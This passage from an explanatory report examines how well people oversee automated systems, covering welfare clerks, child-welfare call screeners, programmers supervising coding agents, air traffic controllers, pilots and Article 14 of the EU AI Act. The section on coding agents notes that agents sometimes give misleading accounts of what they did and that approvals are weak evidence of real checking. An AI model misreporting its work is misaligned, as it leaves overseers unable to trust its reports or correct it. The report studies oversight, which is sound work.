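| Wrong profiles left at the end | 8 | 948 |

The clerks in Office A catch 92 percent of the computer's errors, and those in Office B catch 5.5 percent. A manager who reviewed only the overrides would find that 55 of 58 were right in each office, and might conclude that both were doing well. The missed errors are in the profiles nobody changed. Someone who rechecked 300 of these from each office, chosen at random, would expect to find nearly 30 errors in Office B and probably none in Office A.

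Clerks in Office B might miss errors because they assume the computer is more likely to be right, have too little time to check, or expect trouble from a supervisor if they disagree. Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca (2020), in *AI governance in the public sector*, mention all three as reasons for the low Polish figure. The clerks may also have had no information that the computer had not already used, in which case more time would not have helped.

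The rate can also miss some human influence. Clerks entered the answers themselves, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could in principle have produced it by how she recorded a doubtful answer. The record would then show that she had accepted the computer's decision.

### Call screeners and wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study how people responded to incorrect risk scores. Call screeners there take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016, a computer system has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the system had calculated some scores from faulty inputs. They worked out the correct scores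 and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

Suppose two calls both display a score of 17, but the correct score for the second is 9. Screeners who followed only the displayed score would treat the two calls alike. The researchers found that screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when it was high and they needed a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

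The screeners had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against their own evidence. Many had presumably also learned to judge calls before the score existed. The study does not show whether screeners who had always worked with the score would notice as many errors, or whether the experienced screeners would still notice them after ten years.

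The researchers did not assign the errors at random. A correctly calculated score is also still only a prediction, so a screener who departed from a miscalculated one did not necessarily make the right decision about the child. Screeners also followed many of the miscalculated scores. Still, the result is good evidence that people with their own information do not always defer to a machine. It does not contradict the Polish figure, because the Polish study measured how often clerks changed any profile, right or wrong, while this one measured whether screeners treated correct and miscalculated scores differently.

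### People who supervise coding agents

Programmers now supervise AI agents that edit files and run commands on their computers. The agent often asks for permission before it acts, so its developer can count the answers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of these requests. They refuse about 7 percent, which is 12 times the rate at which the Polish clerks changed profiles. The agent may propose more things that its users don't want, so the higher rate doesn't show that programmers are better supervisors than the clerks.

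*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after each message from the user.

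Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong. The figures fit this interpretation, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while those who have turned off approval requests can only interrupt it. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds or thought of something to add. And people who have used the agent hundreds of times liked it enough to continue, so they may have supervised it differently from the start.

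Another Anthropic figure is more informative because it covers both supervision and results. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Improvements in the agent probably explain at least some of that fall. But Anthropic sells the agent, and its figures do not show how many mistakes its staff missed.

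An approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to check it, a supervisor would need to follow the agent's plan, its choice of tools, its instructions to them and its earlier actions, some of which disappear from view as it works. Agents also sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. A programmer who clicks "yes" on a one-line request to run a command may have understood the command's consequences fully or not at all, and the log would look the same in both cases.

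### Data that would explain a low override rate

An employer who wants to know why people seldom overrule a machine needs more than a count of overrides. Rechecking a random sample of accepted decisions shows whether the machine decides well. The reviewers should not know what the machine decided because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Some decisions have no clear right answer, so several reviewers would have to judge each of those cases to show the employer how often they disagree.

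If the recheck finds many errors, the next question is whether the operators had time to catch them. Logs of how long each case stayed open and which records the operator looked at give a first indication. But an operator may close a case quickly out of either haste or indifference, so a better test is to give a random half of the operators fewer cases. If they then catch many more errors, they were short of time. If they catch no more, they may be deferring to the machine, or may lack the information or skill to do better.

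The employer can separate these explanations by having operators record their own decisions on some cases before they see the machine's. Suppose a clerk chooses the right profile 90 percent of the time when she decides first, but corrects only 5 percent of the machine's errors when she sees its answer first. She has the skill and information to do better, so she is probably deferring. If instead her own decisions contain the same errors as the machine's, telling her to be more independent will achieve little. Repeating the exercise every year would also show whether her unaided decisions were getting worse, which can't be learned from counting overrides.

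## Tests of designs and rules that keep operators involved

An employer who finds that operators miss a machine's errors can change how work is divided between them and the machine, when the machine's advice appears, or how much the operators practise without it. Experimenters have tested several such changes, mostly by measuring whether people noticed errors or accepted advice. Few checked what people could do unaided afterwards, so a change that passes these tests may still do nothing for operators' skills.

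### Giving a task back for a while

Adaptive automation changes the machine's share of the work during operation. It may return a task to the operator on a schedule, when her performance drops, or when she has little else to do.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested briefly handing an automated task back to people. They used a simulated flying task similar to one in which people had caught only about a third of the faults a computer missed. Participants steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while a computer monitored the engine. In one group, everyone monitored the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The comparison groups left the gauges to the computer throughout.

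All the groups caught few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the computer resumed the task, both groups with the adaptive arrangement caught significantly more. The researchers followed them for only about 40 more minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit of ten minutes of manual work at the gauges would last a day or a month.

Working the gauges may have refreshed people's understanding of how a fault looks, or it may only have reminded them that faults happen. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-rays of luggage and found that they missed far more targets when targets were rare. Short retraining periods with frequent targets and feedback reduced the misses. The researchers attributed the misses to people becoming less ready to report a target, not less able to see one. If the same is true of the engine gauges, an employer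 could get the benefit by inserting some practice faults, without returning the task to the operator.

Either way, the remedy addresses effective control, because it helps people notice a failure. The experiment measured the detection of failures, so it does not show that the remedy also preserves skill. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* nevertheless lists the experiment among studies showing that adaptive automation improves performance and awareness, reduces workload and maintains skills. Brian Hilburn, who studied adaptive decision aids for air traffic controllers, was more cautious. He called the evidence for benefits to monitoring and manual skill preliminary, and noted that it came mostly from control and monitoring tasks.

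The timing of the handover could also limit what operators learn from it. Many adaptive systems are designed to keep workload within a comfortable range, so they return tasks to operators in quiet periods and take them away in busy ones. A turbine operator, for example, would practise controlling a valve when nothing was wrong, and the computer would take over just as vibration started to rise.

### Sharing one control

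In haptic shared control, the person and the machine act on the same steering wheel, stick or lever, and each can feel what the other is doing. On a steering wheel, a simple version applies a turning force

T = K · (θ_m − θ)

where θ_m is the wheel angle the computer wants, θ is the actual angle, and K sets how strongly the computer insists. If K is 0.5 newton metres per degree and the wheel is four degrees short of the computer's choice, the driver feels a pull of 2 newton metres. She can let the wheel move or hold it against the pull. With K at zero she is driving manually, and with a very large K she could hardly resist.

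Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer published a test of shared control in 2012 in which 42 people drove round bends in a simulator. Compared with manual driving, shared control reduced the largest sideways error by 11 percent, and drivers reversed the wheel 16 percent less often. Full automation reduced the error by 35 percent but left drivers only watching, so keeping them involved in the steering meant accepting a larger error.

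Bastiaan Petermeijer, Abbink and Joost de Winter later switched the guidance off without warning. Their 32 participants drove with no guidance, with continuous guidance at two strengths, and with two kinds that acted only when the car was more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the middle, and people were more satisfied with it than with the simpler of the two occasional kinds. But their steering was briefly worse after continuous guidance stopped. The occasional guidance also prevented large errors, without this after-effect. This resembles the trade-off in the takeover experiments, where more help improved routine performance but made people perform worse when the automation failed.

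Shared control mainly protects effective control, because the driver can feel what the machine is about to do and can oppose it without first switching it off. It might also support the sense of agency, since light assistance raised people's feeling of control in the joystick experiment, but neither driving study establishes this. It is not known whether shared control preserves skill over years. The driver keeps practising steering, but with help, and the after-effects of continuous guidance suggest that people adapt to that help within a single drive.

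The method also needs a continuous movement to share. A caseworker who approves applications has no wheel through which to feel the computer's preference.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

For decisions of that kind, designers can make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would reduce a meal's carbohydrates but keep its flavour similar. A simulated AI recommended a swap but was sometimes wrong.

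Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and supporting information at once. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think: they had to choose before seeing the advice and could then revise, had to ask for the advice, or had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance, so fewer people followed the AI when it was wrong. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so in a workplace they might do the least for the staff who most need help.

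*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) suggests a further cost. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing its advice agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They also found the advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They took no longer over the task. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it without making them better at telling good advice from bad. That attachment does harm when the AI is usually right and the radiologist is not, though it helps when the AI is often wrong.

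Both experiments concern effective control, meaning the ability to reject a bad suggestion. Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) studied learning, again with decisions about nutrition. People who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions but learned nothing measurable. People who saw only an explanation had to work out the answer themselves, and they did learn. The guided assistant in the Turkish school trial also withheld answers and avoided the harm to learning that the open assistant caused.

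Requiring operators to make a judgement before they see the system's answer might still preserve skills they already have, since they would use those skills on every case. It would also leave a record of their unaided decisions. None of these experiments followed experts long enough to test whether their skills last, and operators who know the answer is coming may enter a careless first guess.

### A machine that decides as the operator would

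If a supervisor must be able to follow the computer's decisions, as Bainbridge held, another remedy may be to have the machine solve problems in the operator's own way. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this idea in air traffic control, where controllers had resisted earlier systems for keeping aircraft apart.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to meet at a right angle. A controller can turn the first behind the second, turn the second behind the first, send one in front, or turn both slightly. All four can be safe. An algorithm might choose the one that adds the least distance, while a controller might prefer one she can then stop watching. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) uses the title phrase to mean the match between the operator's way of solving a problem and the machine's apparent way.

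Nobody had a machine that could reliably copy an individual controller, so the researchers used recordings instead:

1. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, a few of them trainees, resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated traffic scenes. The researchers reused each scene several times, rotated and with the waypoints renamed, so that nobody would recognise it.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into what looked like automated advice.
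3. The same controllers then met the scenes again with this advice. Half of it replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

| Advice | Accepted | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's solution | 145 of 256 (56.6%) | 5.9 seconds |

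Controllers also agreed more strongly with their own solutions, though they said afterwards that they had not recognised them as their own. The display, the right to refuse and the supposed source were the same in both conditions, so the difference probably comes from whether the solution matched the controller's own. But a person had devised every solution, so the experiment compared imitation of oneself with imitation of somebody else, and not with a machine that calculates its own answers.

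Busy traffic raised acceptance from 57.0 to 74.6 percent, almost as much as the match did. Westin considers that controllers may have accepted more advice because time pressure kept them from fully evaluating it, although he later leans towards thinking that they did evaluate it fully. Acceptance can evidently rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

### Why controllers rejected themselves

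Controllers rejected their own solutions 64 times out of 256, although TU Delft's project page, *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, gives 61. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to find out why controllers did this.

The researchers first checked whether controllers were consistent. Each controller faced the same conflict four times in disguised form. Ten of the 14 solved it the same way every time under at least one of the researchers' classifications, such as which aircraft passed behind the other. The finer details varied more, and only three controllers always turned the same aircraft to the right. A machine that copied one recorded solution exactly would therefore reproduce details that the controller might well choose differently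 the next day.

Prejudice against machines did not explain much. In questionnaires, the experienced controllers slightly preferred advice labelled as coming from a person, but the label made no difference to which advice they accepted in the simulator. This comparison included only four or five people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The researchers also gave the trainees a display that showed more of the available manoeuvres. The trainees understood it better and began to use more changes of speed. Their recorded solutions came from the older display, so advice based on them may no longer have matched how they worked. An operator's strategy depends partly on what her display shows, so a machine trained on her past decisions can become out of date when the display changes.

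The benefit of matching was small in these follow-up studies. The experienced controllers accepted both kinds of advice equally often. According to *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, the nine trainees accepted their own solutions more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Personal, group and calculated advice

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* describes a larger experiment, in which Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. One kind of advice then followed the controller's own habits, and another came from a model trained on the whole group. The experiment added a third kind, from a program that did not imitate anyone and instead learned to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from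 their routes.

| Where and which traffic scene | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, scene A | Higher for calculated advice than for personal or group advice |
| Italy, scene B | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scene A | Higher for personal and calculated advice than for group advice |
| Sweden, scene B | Higher for personal and group advice than for calculated advice |

This comparison comes close to separating the effects of imitation from those of automation in general, but no type of advice consistently did better. It is also a poor test of imitation, because 36 decisions were too few to train a model of one person, so the researchers built the personal advice themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. In the first Italian scene, controllers rated the calculated advice as more like their own solutions than the advice meant to copy them.

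Controllers' responses seem to have depended heavily on how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft. The calculated advice aimed for about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers who usually kept aircraft about that far apart generally responded better to it. The calculated advice also appeared earlier than most personal advice in Italy and later in Sweden, so timing could explain some of the differences. Controllers did not accept the advice more when it was explained in more detail, perhaps because the detail made an unwelcome distance easier to see.

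Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable, but their results support this only in some scenes. They suggest letting controllers adjust a few settings, such as the preferred distance, in a system that otherwise calculates its advice. This would capture a preference that clearly matters to controllers without requiring thousands of examples from each of them.

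### Acceptance is not skill

None of these experiments measured whether controllers kept their skill. The controllers worked with the advice for a session, and no experiment compared their unaided performance before and after months of using it. A system that always offered a controller her own solution might even give her less practice, because she would have little reason to look for another. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, Borst, Visser and colleagues describe a fear in aviation that smarter support will erode controllers' hands-on skills, and they look to training as the response.

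Whether controllers keep effective control when advice matches their style is also uncertain. In the Shannon experiment, the researchers told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, so the experiment did not test how well they would catch bad advice. Suppose a future system gave a controller 40 faulty suggestions, and she accepted them at the rates found in Shannon. She would accept 30 if they matched her style and about 23 if they did not. Westin warns that a matched system can gain trust regardless of its reliability. He thinks that matching may be most useful when a new system is introduced, and that it may suit teams badly because controllers who hand traffic to each other benefit from working alike.

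A machine matched to a controller's style also depends on a skill that using the machine might weaken. The Shannon controllers had styles to copy because they resolved conflicts by hand. After ten years of accepting the machine's advice, a controller might have no independent style left to record, and a recruit might never develop one. The machine would then keep reproducing how its operators used to work.

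### Flying by hand

Aviation regulators have taken the more direct approach of asking pilots to practise. In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA told airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems does not reinforce manual skills, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low. Europe's aviation safety agency issued similar advice that year. A 2022 FAA circular on flight path management recommends that airlines have policies and training for manual flying, and also covers monitoring. Airlines are not required to follow this advice.

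Aviation rules require pilots to train and be tested in some unaided skills. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall, both of which the Air France 447 crew failed to do. Regular proficiency checks also include hand-flying, such as an instrument approach with one engine simulated as failed.

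These checks are meant to establish that a pilot is good enough, and they can miss a gradual decline. All the pilots in Ebbatson's study had just passed one, yet an examiner judged that about a fifth fell below the standard their airline wanted. In 2016, the US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual skills and their ability to monitor automation, and that it could not easily tell how often pilots got to fly by hand.

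The advice to hand-fly rests on comparisons between pilots who may differ in more than recent practice. An airline could test it by asking a random half of its crews to fly more approaches by hand for a year. Even if this improved their hand-flying, it might not help with the tasks Casner's pilots found hardest, which were navigating without the computer and working out which instrument had failed. Crews practice neither when they turn off the autopilot but still follow the computer's route.

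### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, including many used to assess people for welfare benefits or jobs. Providers have to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversight must be enabled, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
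- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

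These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as benefit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through EU product-safety law.

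The Act requires more than a right to overrule, since overseers must also understand the system and be aware of automation bias. But neither article requires anyone to measure what the overseer can do with the system switched off, or how many of its errors she catches. An overseer could count as competent for having completed a course. Two welfare offices could give their staff the same display, training and stop button, even if staff in one catch most of the computer's errors and staff in the other miss nearly all of them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize rules of this kind for barely addressing whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision.

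In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Article 14's requirement of "effective" oversight could be read to require such evidence, and technical standards or courts may eventually do so, but the text does not specify what evidence would be sufficient.

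### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

Almost none of the many remedies suggested for supervisors of AI agents have been tested. Mitchell and colleagues list many of these remedies, some drawn from older research on other kinds of automation, but do not test them on agents. Some would change what the supervisor sees. An agent might finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, or ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement. This could restore some effective control by giving the supervisor time to think, though a long list of changes may be as easy to skim as a series of requests.

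Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. Airports already test their screeners this way, by inserting artificial images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Planted errors would measure oversight without relying on approvals, which matters if developers train agents on what tired people approve. A precise measurement would require many planted errors. A supervisor who catches 12 out of 20 has a measured rate of 60 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. The employer would also have to remove every planted error she misses before it does damage. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

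Proposals for protecting skill include regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The endoscopists in Poland and Japan already alternated between working with and without AI, yet unaided detection fell in Poland, so alternation alone may not be enough. Nobody has established how much unaided work people need to maintain a skill.

In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) offer questions for developers of machine-learning systems to ask, at each stage of their work, about how a system might affect its users' autonomy. One of their concerns is that users may never develop the competence to decide for themselves. The questions could help developers notice this risk before anyone depends on the system, but they are a conceptual proposal, and a developer can answer them without testing any users.
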